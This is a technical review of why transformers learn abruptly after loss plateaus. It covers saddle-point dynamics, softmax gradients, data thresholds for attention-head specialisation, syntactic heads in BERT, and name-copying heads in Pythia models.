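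"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of abilities emerging suddenly in larger models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. It also rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, which turned the sudden jumps into smooth curves.

The objection doesn't explain the drops in these small models. Squared error falls whenever the matrix model's answer gets closer to the true number, and cross-entropy falls whenever the moving-window model assigns a higher probability to the right token. Neither measure has a threshold, yet both drop suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, while each of these curves follows one model through training.

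Some jumps in language models remain when researchers measure probability or loss instead of accuracy. In the Pythia runs, the probability of the correct token rose abruptly between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice tests, the probability of the correct answer improved only after the general training loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained 80 copies of a small language model, each with a different random last layer. The copies split into a group that learned to answer multiple-choice questions and a group that didn't, and the split remained when the researchers measured loss.

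The metric does affect when a change seems to begin. In Billa's small transformers, the log-probability of the right answer reached its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. The metric can also make a model seem to have knowledge that its answers don't show. Just before the smallest model passed 50% on two-digit addition, it gave the exact answer 43% of the time, while a linear probe on its hidden states identified 75% of the answer's tokens. But these sums have two or three digits, and getting each digit right 75% of the time would make the whole answer right only 42 to 56% of the time. The difference in scoring could therefore explain the whole gap. It can't explain the gap for copying five tokens, where the probe scored 81% and the model 0%, because 81% per token would still make about 35% of answers fully correct.

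## Why does it take so long to learn where to attend?

Gopalani and Hu shortened or lengthened a plateau by changing how much attention fell on the right positions, but they do not explain why a model takes so long to find those positions by itself. Some explanations concern the optimiser, which may have very little gradient to follow at first. Others concern the data, since a model may need a certain number of examples before the right attention pattern is useful.

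### Two weights that must multiply to 1

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, its output is their product, and the right output is 1. The loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. If they start out equal they stay equal, and their product $s = ab$ follows

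$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-s) = 2s(1-s).$$

When the product starts at $s = 0.0001$, it takes 3.5 time units to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405 in the first stage and from 0.405 to 0.005 in the second. Starting at $s = 0.00000001$ lengthens the first stage to 8.1 units but leaves the second at 2.2.

The product itself grows smoothly. It doubles about every 0.35 units throughout the plateau, but an increase from 0.0001 to 0.0002 barely changes the loss.

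The point $a = b = 0$ is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls if both weights grow together and rises if they move in opposite directions. A model that starts exactly there never leaves, and one that starts nearby leaves slowly because the gradient is still small.

The delay depends heavily on how many weights have to work together. With three equal weights, each one follows $da/dt = a^2(1-a^3)$.

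| Weights in the product | Starting value of each | Time for the product to reach 0.1 | Further time to reach 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98 | 2.0 |

A single weight has no plateau, but an attention head is more like the last row because its effect on the output depends on its queries, keys and values, the embeddings it computes them from, and the later weights that use its output. A part that is useful only together with others therefore tends to learn late.

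The toy model has no positions to choose between, no data and no noise from sampling batches. It also leaves out Adam, the optimiser in the matrix experiment, which divides each weight's correction by the recent size of its gradient. Without noise, Adam would move both weights at a steady speed however small the gradient was, and the long first stage would disappear. In real training, noise keeps that divisor large, so progress can still be slow when the signal is weak. Noise can also help an optimiser escape a saddle, although *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the time spent near one can still dominate training.

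### From one saddle to the next

If we add a second pair of weights to the toy model, with a product that must reach 0.2 instead of 1, the loss falls, flattens and falls again. Both products start at 0.0001, but the first reaches 0.9 after 5.7 units of time, while the second takes 13.5 to get a tenth of the way to its target. This is a small case of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, which Barez and colleagues describe as gradient descent passing near successive saddle points and learning more complex solutions as it goes.

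Attention heads can behave like this too. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on sequences in which each token depends on the twelve before it, divided into three groups of unequal importance. By step 60 all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

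Smaller initial attention weights slowed this process, as the toy model predicts. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the first pattern. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one of them first and the other two together, so the separate stages depend on both the data and the optimiser.

*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why attention starts learning later than the rest of the model in a one-layer transformer with very small initial weights. At first, the gradient on the query and key weights is zero to leading order, because changing where the head attends has no effect until the embeddings and output weights carry some information. Those weights grow first and bring the model close to a second saddle. There the attention weights grow exponentially, at a rate that depends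 on the fourth power of the size of the embedding and output weights. The matrix model's token embeddings also settled before the drop, which fits this order.

The order in which a transformer's parts are trained can decide whether it learns at all. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) study a one-head transformer that must say whether a string contains a particular symbol, without being told which symbol. They prove that training fails for some symbols if it takes one gradient step on uniform attention and then trains the output layer. Training succeeds if it takes one step on the output layer, then one on attention, and then trains the output layer further.

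This can be consistent with Gopalani and Hu's finding that supplying a finished attention map removes the plateau while supplying a finished MLP does not. Attention may need another part of the model in place before it can start learning, but if the model learns that part quickly, supplying it in advance saves little time.

Direct evidence that real plateaus are saddles is weaker. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) reports that the gradient stays small during plateaus and spikes between them. But under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so a plateau nearly always has a small gradient, whatever its cause. The slower learning from smaller initial weights is better evidence. Gopalani and Hu point out that proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics in transformers need strong assumptions, such as diagonal attention matrices and initial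 weights close to zero. Barez and colleagues add that the connection between these dynamics and head specialisation is not fully established in realistic transformers.

### Does the softmax shrink the gradient?

Another explanation blames the softmax. If a position has attention weight $\alpha_j$ and score $z_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j).$$

The derivative of an attention weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. When a head spreads its attention evenly over 49 positions, the derivative is about 0.02, so changing a score has little effect on where the head attends. The derivative is also close to zero when one position already has nearly all the weight.

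*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) studied this with composite pictures containing two digits and two items of clothing. The model must classify the item at the top right if the digits match and the one at the bottom left if they don't. The transformers soon learned to classify clothing, but chose between the two items at random for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). Linear probes could read the digits from the hidden states in every layer, so the model had the information but didn't combine it. The gradients on the query and key weights were three to ten times smaller than those on the value weights, and they came mostly from the clothing.

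They then tried several remedies. The softmax normally divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which was 8 here, and dividing by a smaller number makes attention more selective. A variant called NormSoftmax instead divides by the spread of the scores when that is smaller. In the harder version of the task, the digits and clothing could swap places within each row.

| Change | Runs that learned the full task | Average epoch of the jump, successful runs | Successful runs, harder version |
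| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| Scores divided by 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

These effects are large, and NormSoftmax gives the model no information about which positions matter. But the softmax can't be the whole explanation, because Gopalani and Hu's linear-attention model also had a plateau, though a shorter one.

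The remedies are also consistent with the saddle account. Dividing small scores by a small number enlarges the differences between them, so attention becomes selective even while the queries and keys are still small. In the toy model, this is like starting further from the saddle. Rescaling the gradients failed on the harder version, which suggests that gradient size was only part of the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the failure to where the gradient comes from, since making it larger doesn't help much if it mainly improves the recognition of clothing.

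### Longer inputs and harder patterns

Neither explanation so far says why some attention patterns take much longer to learn than others. Baherwani and colleagues varied the pattern directly in the task with bits. Each training sequence contains $S$ random bits followed by $S$ output bits, and each output bit is the parity of $s$ particular input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise). In matrix form the rule is

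$$y = Ax \bmod 2,$$

where each row of $A$ has exactly $s$ ones. They call this the linear-map task. The matrix stays fixed during a training run, so the model has to discover which bits each output depends on.

With 8 input bits, a one-layer transformer could learn the task for every value of $s$. With 16 bits, it struggled most when each output depended on about half of them. With 32 bits, it almost always failed within 10,000 steps, except when $s$ was 1 or 32.

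Much of the delay comes from the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. When an output depends on every bit, there is only one possible pattern, and uniform attention already matches it.

For 16 bits with $s = 8$, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When it was given a bonus for attending to the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Computing a parity is therefore fairly easy for the model once it attends to the right bits.

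Attention patterns of the same size may not be equally hard to find. When a parity depends on three bits, attending to only two of them gives no information about the answer, so a partly correct pattern does little to reduce the loss. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews evidence that standard neural networks in general learn such parities abruptly, after a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length, with a larger exponent when more bits are relevant. The matrix task is difficult in a similar but milder way, because attending to the right entries reduces the loss only once the model can combine them nonlinearly.

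The task with coloured cells separates input length from pattern complexity, because each cell depends on three earlier cells however long the row is. Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer models on rows of 4 to 256 cells, and the plateau lasted longer on longer rows. With the attention bonus, it lasted about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly did not affect how long the plateau lasted, unless the task became too hard to learn. They kept the number of tokens in each batch fixed, so batches of longer rows contained fewer examples, and noisier gradients could account for part of the increase with row length.

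Architecture also matters. MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with learned weights for mixing positions, learned the linear-map task about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. It can directly store the different fixed pattern that the linear maps need for each output position, but it has to learn the local pattern for the coloured cells separately at every position, even though the pattern is always the same. Transformers with more heads reached a lower loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so with more heads, one is more likely to find it.

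Repetition in the data can make it easier to learn where to attend. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies a regression task in which the model must also find the one relevant token in a sequence, and its small transformers go through a plateau when the sequence has 512 tokens. It describes benefits from repeating the relevant token within a sequence and from making the same token relevant in many training examples.

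### A copy head at a critical amount of data

The accounts in this group concern how much data a model needs before the right attention pattern becomes the best solution, regardless of how long an optimiser would take to find it. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer, single-head model that must output the previous token at every position. The head can attend evenly to the whole sequence or become a copy head, which attends only to the previous token.

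The Bayesian theory starts from a prior that makes large weights improbable before the model has seen any data, then calculates which attention pattern is most probable after $P$ training sequences. Copying requires large differences between attention scores, which the prior penalises by a fixed amount. But copying also explains the training data better, and this advantage grows with $P$, so it outweighs the penalty beyond a critical number of sequences.

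With softmax attention, attending evenly to the whole sequence and copying are two separate solutions, and the more probable solution changes suddenly from the first to the second when the dataset reaches about 300 sequences. Networks trained with Adam on datasets of different sizes also showed a sharp drop in loss at about that size. With linear attention, the head first learned to attend evenly, then shifted gradually towards copying as the dataset grew.

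The critical amount also depends on the sequence length $L$. For softmax attention it grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$, so going from 25 to 100 tokens would multiply it by about eight. Longer inputs therefore make the right pattern harder to justify from the data, in addition to any effect they have on the optimiser.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition happens without warning. Gopalani and Hu saw attention rise gradually during a plateau, but the two findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Each point on Lavie and colleagues' curve is a separate model trained on a fixed dataset, while Gopalani and Hu followed one model through training. For the same reason, the gradual change with linear attention doesn't imply that such a model learns gradually over time, and Gopalani and Hu's linear-attention model had an abrupt drop in loss.

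### Heads that differ without having learned anything useful

*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to several heads. In its model, each sequence consists of random vectors, and the heads must find the one that also contains a hidden signal. In the simplest case the signal has two components. One always points the same way, while the other flips its sign at random from sequence to sequence. Two identical heads can use the constant component, but to use the flipping one they have to specialise, with one head for each sign.

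The result depends on the number of training sequences per dimension and on the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. There are three phases:

- With little data, the two heads are identical and use only the constant component.
- With more data and weak regularisation, the heads become different, but only in directions unrelated to the signal. They fit accidents of the training sample and have learned nothing about the flipping component.
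- With enough data, each head responds to one sign of the flipping component, and the error on new sequences falls.

Strong regularisation removes the middle phase. During that phase, a researcher looking at attention maps would see two distinct heads and might wrongly conclude that they had specialised usefully. The phase is unlikely to explain the varied heads seen in the matrix model before its loss drops, because that model has no fixed sample to overfit.

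When the hidden signal has several components of unequal strength, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one. These stages resemble those in Yüksel and colleagues' training runs, but they come from increasing the dataset and would exist even with a perfect optimiser. Catteau and colleagues derived these results with the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not rigorously justified for this model, but numerical experiments agreed with the results. They also trained BERT models on datasets of different sizes, and heads that track grammar appeared over a fairly narrow range of sizes.

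### Separating the optimiser from the data

The saddle and softmax accounts attribute the delay to the optimiser and to how the architecture arranges the weights being trained, while Lavie and colleagues and Catteau and colleagues focus on the data, given an architecture and a penalty on large weights. The experiments on input length fit both kinds of explanation, because a longer input weakens the gradient from each relevant position and adds patterns that the data must rule out.

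Catteau and colleagues show that the two kinds of explanation can be closely linked. Let $C$ measure how steeply the loss curves downwards at the saddle in the direction of the first useful feature. With very small initial weights of size $\eta$, dimension $D$ and strong regularisation $\lambda$, they find approximately

$$\text{escape time} \approx \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}, \qquad \text{critical data per dimension} \approx \frac{\lambda}{C}.$$

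A feature with a small $C$ takes longer to learn and also needs more data, so longer plateaus on harder tasks can't show which explanation is right.

Supplying the correct attention pattern doesn't show whether the delay comes from the data or from optimisation, because it helps the optimiser but also gives the model information that it would otherwise have to get from the data. Changes to the optimiser or the softmax are better tests because they add no information about the task. NormSoftmax made the jump come much earlier, and the ordinary models all succeeded when Hoffmann and colleagues trained them for 3,000 epochs, so the data for that task were sufficient and the delay came from optimisation. Similarly, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of an update across directions, stops linear-attention heads from growing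 one at a time.

The matrix experiment mixes the two factors, since every training step also brings 256 new matrices. One could separate them by saving the roughly one million matrices the model has seen by step 4,000 and continuing training on only those. If the loss on new matrices still dropped at around step 15,000, the model would already have had enough data at step 4,000, and the other 11,000 steps would be a delay in optimisation. If it never dropped, even with much longer training and other optimisers, the number of matrices would be the more likely limit.

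Changing the batch size would be a simpler test, but the result would be harder to interpret. With batches four times as large, a drop that depended only on the number of examples would come at about step 3,750. But larger batches also make the gradient less noisy, which could make the drop come earlier through its effect on the optimiser.

Catteau and colleagues propose a similar test for BERT. They would train it on fixed datasets of many sizes, with several training procedures, and continue each run until it converges. If the specialised heads always appeared at the same dataset size, however long each procedure took, that would be good evidence for a limit set by the data.

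## Do models trained to fill in missing words change in the same way?

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on books and Wikipedia. In each of three runs, its loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Gopalani and colleagues cite this as the precedent for the drop in their matrix experiment. The Dutch BERT in *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) also had a sudden drop in validation loss, between the 16th and 20th passes through its training text.

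Gopalani and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues did not use new data at every step. This difference hardly matters before the drop. Devlin and colleagues trained the original BERT on similar text with about the same number of tokens per step, and each pass through the data took roughly 25,000 steps (a million steps for about 40 passes). So nearly all the text in Chen and colleagues' runs was still new to the model when the loss began to fall.

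### Heads that follow grammar

In a dependency parse, every word except the main verb attaches to one other word, called its parent. The sentence "The bird builds ugly nests", which expands an example from Chen and colleagues, has this parse:

| Word | Parent | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | bird | Determiner |
| bird | builds | Subject |
| ugly | nests | Adjective |
| nests | builds | Object |

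If "nests" is masked, "builds" and "ugly" are the most useful clues. In a trained BERT, some heads attend mainly along one kind of relation, such as from objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. Of BERT's heads, these are the most like the matrix model's row and column heads, since both connect a gap to the places likely to hold relevant evidence.

The unlabelled attachment score measures how well the attention maps match the parse. For each head, the guess at the parent of word $i$ is whichever other word has the largest attention weight to or from it:

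$$\hat p(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i}\ \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji}).$$

Chen and colleagues keep the most accurate head for each relation. The score is the fraction of words whose parent these heads identify correctly, so three correct parents out of the four above would give 0.75. The score is "unlabelled" because it is based only on finding the right parent, not on naming the relation.

This BERT has 144 heads, so choosing the best one for each relation inflates the score somewhat, even in an untrained model. But the choice works the same way at every checkpoint, so it can't produce a sudden rise.

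### The order of events

To test grammar, Chen and colleagues used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is acceptable and "These patients do respect himself" is not. They scored each sentence by masking its words one at a time and adding up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the original words. They counted a pair as correct if the acceptable sentence scored higher. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs correct.

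The changes came in this order:

1. At around step 20,000 the loss began its steep fall, and the attachment score jumped.
2. The attachment score levelled off while the loss was still falling.
3. During this later part of the drop, accuracy on BLiMP started to climb sharply. By step 100,000 it averaged 74%, and the loss was 1.77.

They dated each change by the point where a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

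$$\arg\max_t\ [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)].$$

This formula returns a training step for any curve, even a smooth one, so only the curves themselves can show that the changes were abrupt. Both changes remained abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones (the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the acceptable sentence). The learning rate doesn't explain the changes either, because it had stopped rising at step 10,000.

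The timing suggests that BERT needs syntactic heads before it can handle grammar, but another of their results seems to conflict with this. Across 25 publicly released BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the attachment score did not correlate with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. All 25 were fully trained, however, so the comparison shows that slightly more syntactic attention doesn't improve a finished model. It can't show what would happen to a model with very little.

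### Changing the structure during training

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{MLM} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \Big(\max_h \alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{h}_{ji}\Big).$$

Here $L_{MLM}$ is BERT's usual loss on masked words, the sum covers all pairs of a word and its parent, and each maximum is over all the heads. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs, and the reported loss excludes the extra term.

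| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure encouraged | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, grammar scores did not rise sharply. This is stronger evidence that the structure causes the rise than the order of events is. It is also better in one respect than ablating a finished model, which may fail only because its other parts have adapted to having the component that was removed. But the difference in BLiMP accuracy is only about two standard errors at either checkpoint, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

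Encouraging syntactic attention in BERT made the loss fall sooner but left it much higher in the end, and grammar scores barely changed. Evidently, BERT does not benefit from more syntactic attention than it develops by itself.

The penalty may also have removed more than syntactic attention. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words. This could explain some of the loss in grammatical ability, whether or not the heads followed a parse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause might be something closely tied to the structure they targeted. In support of syntactic attention as the cause, they note that when they shifted the jump in attachment score earlier or later, the rise in grammatical ability still came after it. Penalising attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances would be a good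 control.

Suppressing the structure also made a different improvement happen earlier. At around step 6,000, well before the normal drop, the suppressed models' loss began to fall sharply. Their predictions improved on long test passages before short ones, which suggests that they had learned to use words from a wider stretch of text.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two strategies compete. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000 made models slightly better at step 100,000 than normally trained ones, but the advantage was gone by step 300,000. Lifting it around step 6,000, in the middle of the early improvement, produced the worst models. When the penalty stayed on much longer, the attachment score no longer jumped after it was lifted.

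### Varying the text instead of the training time

In an ordinary training run, the number of steps and the amount of text increase together. Catteau and colleagues separated the two by training BERT-Small on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five random seeds for each size. BERT-Small has four layers with eight heads each, like the matrix model. Each sequence had 128 tokens, and the masked positions stayed the same throughout training.

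Every run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so training passed through the largest dataset about 43 times and the smallest about 2,560 times. Catteau and colleagues reported each model's results from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate validation text.

The attachment score was low for small datasets and rose sharply over a limited range of sizes, where the validation loss also changed abruptly. Results varied most across the five seeds near this range. Heads for four common relations, including subjects and determiners, appeared at about the same dataset size. These scores cannot be compared with those of Chen and colleagues, because Catteau and colleagues used the single best head for all relations together.

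Catteau and colleagues used each model's best checkpoint, which complicates the comparison a little. Models trained on little text soon begin to memorise it, so their best checkpoint comes after less training. But the researchers also followed separate runs on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences for 15,000 steps, and syntactic heads still emerged abruptly only when the dataset was large enough. The heads also emerged at four different learning rates, although the amount of text required can depend on the learning rate when training stops early.

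These runs show that extra training can't make up for too little text. They also suggest that a shortage of data doesn't explain most of the much longer plateau in Chen and colleagues' runs. Syntactic heads formed in BERT-Small with 60,000 short sequences. Chen and colleagues' models had processed that many sequences, each four times as long, by about step 235, but their attachment score didn't jump until some 20,000 steps into training. Their BERT was larger and may have needed more text, but the optimiser is a more likely cause of most of the delay.

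### What copying is worth to BERT

Copying removes about 70% of the matrix model's loss, but BERT's loss covers only the 15% of tokens chosen for prediction. Devlin and colleagues replaced 80% of these tokens with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. If "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", for example, BERT's input usually has a mask in its place, but sometimes has the original word or a random one, such as "apple".

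Copying can therefore help with only a tenth of the scored tokens. Suppose a model that ignores the passage and predicts from word frequencies has an average loss of $H$. A simple way to add copying is to give half the probability to whatever word is visible at a position and spread the other half according to frequency. The loss is then about $\ln 2$ where the word is unchanged and $H + \ln 2$ where it is random, and it stays at $H$ where there is a mask:

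$$0.8H + 0.1\ln 2 + 0.1(H + \ln 2) = 0.9H + 0.14.$$

If $H$ is 6, copying lowers the loss to about 5.5, a reduction of 8%. Copying would not lower the loss if none of the chosen tokens were left unchanged. When Devlin and colleagues replaced every chosen token with a mask, BERT's later accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 84.3% instead of 84.2%.

The random tokens also make context useful for predicting visible words, because a visible word that BERT has to predict may be wrong. In the matrix experiment, visible entries are always correct, so the model can copy them without using the rest of the table.

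### BERT's early predictions

Since copying earns so little, it can't explain the level of BERT's loss before the drop. What matters is how BERT fills the masked positions. The matrix model outputs 0 there, the best constant guess under squared error. With BERT's loss, the expected cost of predicting probabilities $q_w$ for words with frequencies $p_w$ is

$$-\sum_w p_w \ln q_w,$$

which is lowest when $q_w = p_w$. The equivalent of outputting 0 in every gap is to predict the overall word frequencies in every gap.

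Chang and Bergen (2021) found in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* that BERT does roughly this. They compared its predictions for masked tokens with several reference distributions at about 200 checkpoints during training. The predictions first moved towards the overall word frequencies, then away from them while continuing to approach the probabilities expected from the two neighbouring words alone. Later they moved away from those probabilities too. The pattern was stronger in LSTMs, an older kind of network. Early in training, one LSTM gave "lollipop" a lower probability than random guessing would have, as we would expect if it had learned only that the word is rare.

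In *DecBERT*, Luo, Xi and colleagues (2022) trained one BERT with positional embeddings and one without, which can't use word order. The normal model's loss was almost flat from step 1,000 to step 8,000, then fell rapidly until about step 10,000. Until that fall, the two models had almost the same loss. By the end of training, the loss was about 1.5 for the normal model and 5.9 for the one without positional embeddings (converted from perplexity).

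Luo and colleagues conclude that BERT on its plateau is a bag-of-words model, meaning that its predictions depend on which words are present but not on their order. The matching losses show that BERT gained almost nothing from word order, but not how much it used the surrounding words, because two models that used only word frequencies would also have matching losses. If BERT did use the surrounding words, its plateau differs from that of the matrix model. "Goalkeeper" anywhere in a passage makes "football" more likely, whereas an unordered collection of visible entries doesn't indicate whether a missing entry is positive or negative.

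Masked language models learn to copy early, though the loss barely rewards it. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) studied ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers share their weights. They gave it complete sentences and checked whether its output at each position matched the word there. ALBERT learned to reproduce these visible words much faster than it learned to predict masked ones. It could reproduce common function words such as determiners and prepositions first, and proper nouns last. BERT behaved similarly. A likely reason is that each layer adds to the vector already at a position, so information about the visible word reaches the output unless something overwrites it.

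### Which parts of the matrix result carry over

The role of position carries over best from the matrix model to BERT. In the matrix model, relearning the positional embeddings alone took almost 40,000 steps. When Luo and colleagues gave BERT fixed sinusoidal positional embeddings instead of learned ones, the plateau disappeared, although the loss later in training was higher. In another version, each of the first two layers could attend in only one direction, which gives the model some information about order from the start. This shortened the plateau from about 7,000 steps to 3,000. The learning rate was still rising during these steps, but both models used the same schedule, so it can't explain the difference.

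BERT also makes a default guess for missing items, but bases it on word frequencies instead of guessing zero. Heads that attend to relevant positions also appear at about the time of the drop. However, the description of the drop as a change from copying to inference doesn't fit BERT. BERT may well copy visible words during its plateau, but this has little effect on its loss, and the drop comes from better predictions for words it can't see.

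The specialised heads also seem to matter less to BERT's loss. If the plateau in Chen and colleagues' runs was near 5.9, the loss Luo and colleagues measured without word order, then by step 100,000 normal training had lowered the loss by about 4.1, and training with syntactic attention suppressed had lowered it by about 3.9. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different data, but the suppressed models clearly made most of the same progress by other means. In the matrix model, disabling the nine mask-ignoring heads removed most of the ability to infer. But that test used a finished model, and a matrix model trained from the start with a penalty on column attention might also learn another way to fill the gaps.

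## Do next-word language models copy before they infer?

Unlike BERT and the matrix model, most current language models predict the next token. On at least one task, some of them copy the wrong item before they learn to pick the right one. Dahiya and Blondin studied this in the Pythia models with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

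For each sentence they compared the model's scores for the two names. A score, or logit, is the number $\ell$ that the model gives each token before the softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is

$$LD = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John}),$$

which is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Accuracy is the share of sentences where the difference is positive, so guessing would score 0.5.

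The Pythia model with 160 million parameters starts near 50% accuracy, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later gets nearly every sentence right. Its loss on ordinary text falls the whole time, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, with no plateau or other sign that the model is getting worse at this task. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine further runs of the same size, to 27.7% on average.

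The model prefers "John" only relative to "Mary". At the low point it gives "John" a probability of about 2.4% and "Mary" about 1.2%. Its top prediction is neither name on 98.67% of the sentences, so someone reading its output would rarely see the error.

### Heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the attention heads that push the model towards "John". Choosing heads and measuring their effect on the same sentences would exaggerate the effect, so they used separate sentences for each stage:

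1. They replaced the output of each head in turn and kept the heads whose replacement helped the correct name. In the 160-million-parameter model this left 21 of 144.
2. They ranked these heads on a second set of sentences and then froze the list.
3. On sentences with two different names in place of the repeated one, they computed each listed head's average output at the final position.
4. On new sentences with a repeated name, they put these averages in place of the heads' actual outputs.

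The averaging matters because an output taken from a single sentence could introduce another name, and "John" might then become less likely only because the new name became more likely.

The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, by 0.29 at 410 million and by 0.38 at 1 billion. For scale, the smallest model's average difference on the main test sentences was −0.75. Dahiya and Blondin also built 200 comparison sets from other heads in the same layers, matched to the chosen heads on how much they attended to the names and how strongly they affected the output. These sets changed the difference by between −0.02 and 0.06, while the chosen heads changed it by 1.09 on the same sentences. The contrast was much weaker in a second model of this size that they trained themselves, where the chosen heads scored 0.319 and the best comparison set scored 0.316.

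This shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin kept the sentence the same and replaced only the listed heads' value vectors at the first "John" with ones from a sentence that had a different name there. In the 160-million-parameter model, the logit for "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit for the substituted name rose by 2.3. The heads therefore pass on the identity of whichever name the value vectors encode.

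Copying could favour "John" simply because the name occurs twice. Alternatively, the model might detect that the two names match and increase the name's logit further. Two mentions should then raise the logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. In all four models tested, they raised it by less than that sum.

In the early model, a linear probe can tell from the hidden state at the second "John" whether the name has occurred before. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230, while control directions made almost no difference. So this information was not causing the error, and the model was apparently already using it slightly to favor the right answer.

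### The head that turns the preference around

To study the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin started from the end of training and looked for the single head whose replacement most weakened the preference for "Mary". The head they found attends from the final position to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. They then followed this head back through the earlier checkpoints.

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit for "John" |
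| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The attention pattern appears within 1,000 steps, but the head's effect on the logit takes much longer to grow. At step 3,000, the head's attention to the second "John" has reached about 90% of its final value, while its effect on the logit has reached only about 20%. Attention maps alone would therefore make the head look almost fully developed at that point.

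Dahiya and Blondin then copied this one head's final weights, including its output weights, into the model at its low point. They did the same with the corresponding head at the two larger sizes.

| Parameters | Logit difference at the low point | With the transplanted head | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy with the transplant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35% | 0.687 |
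| 410 million | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 68% | 0.893 |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 41% | 0.810 |

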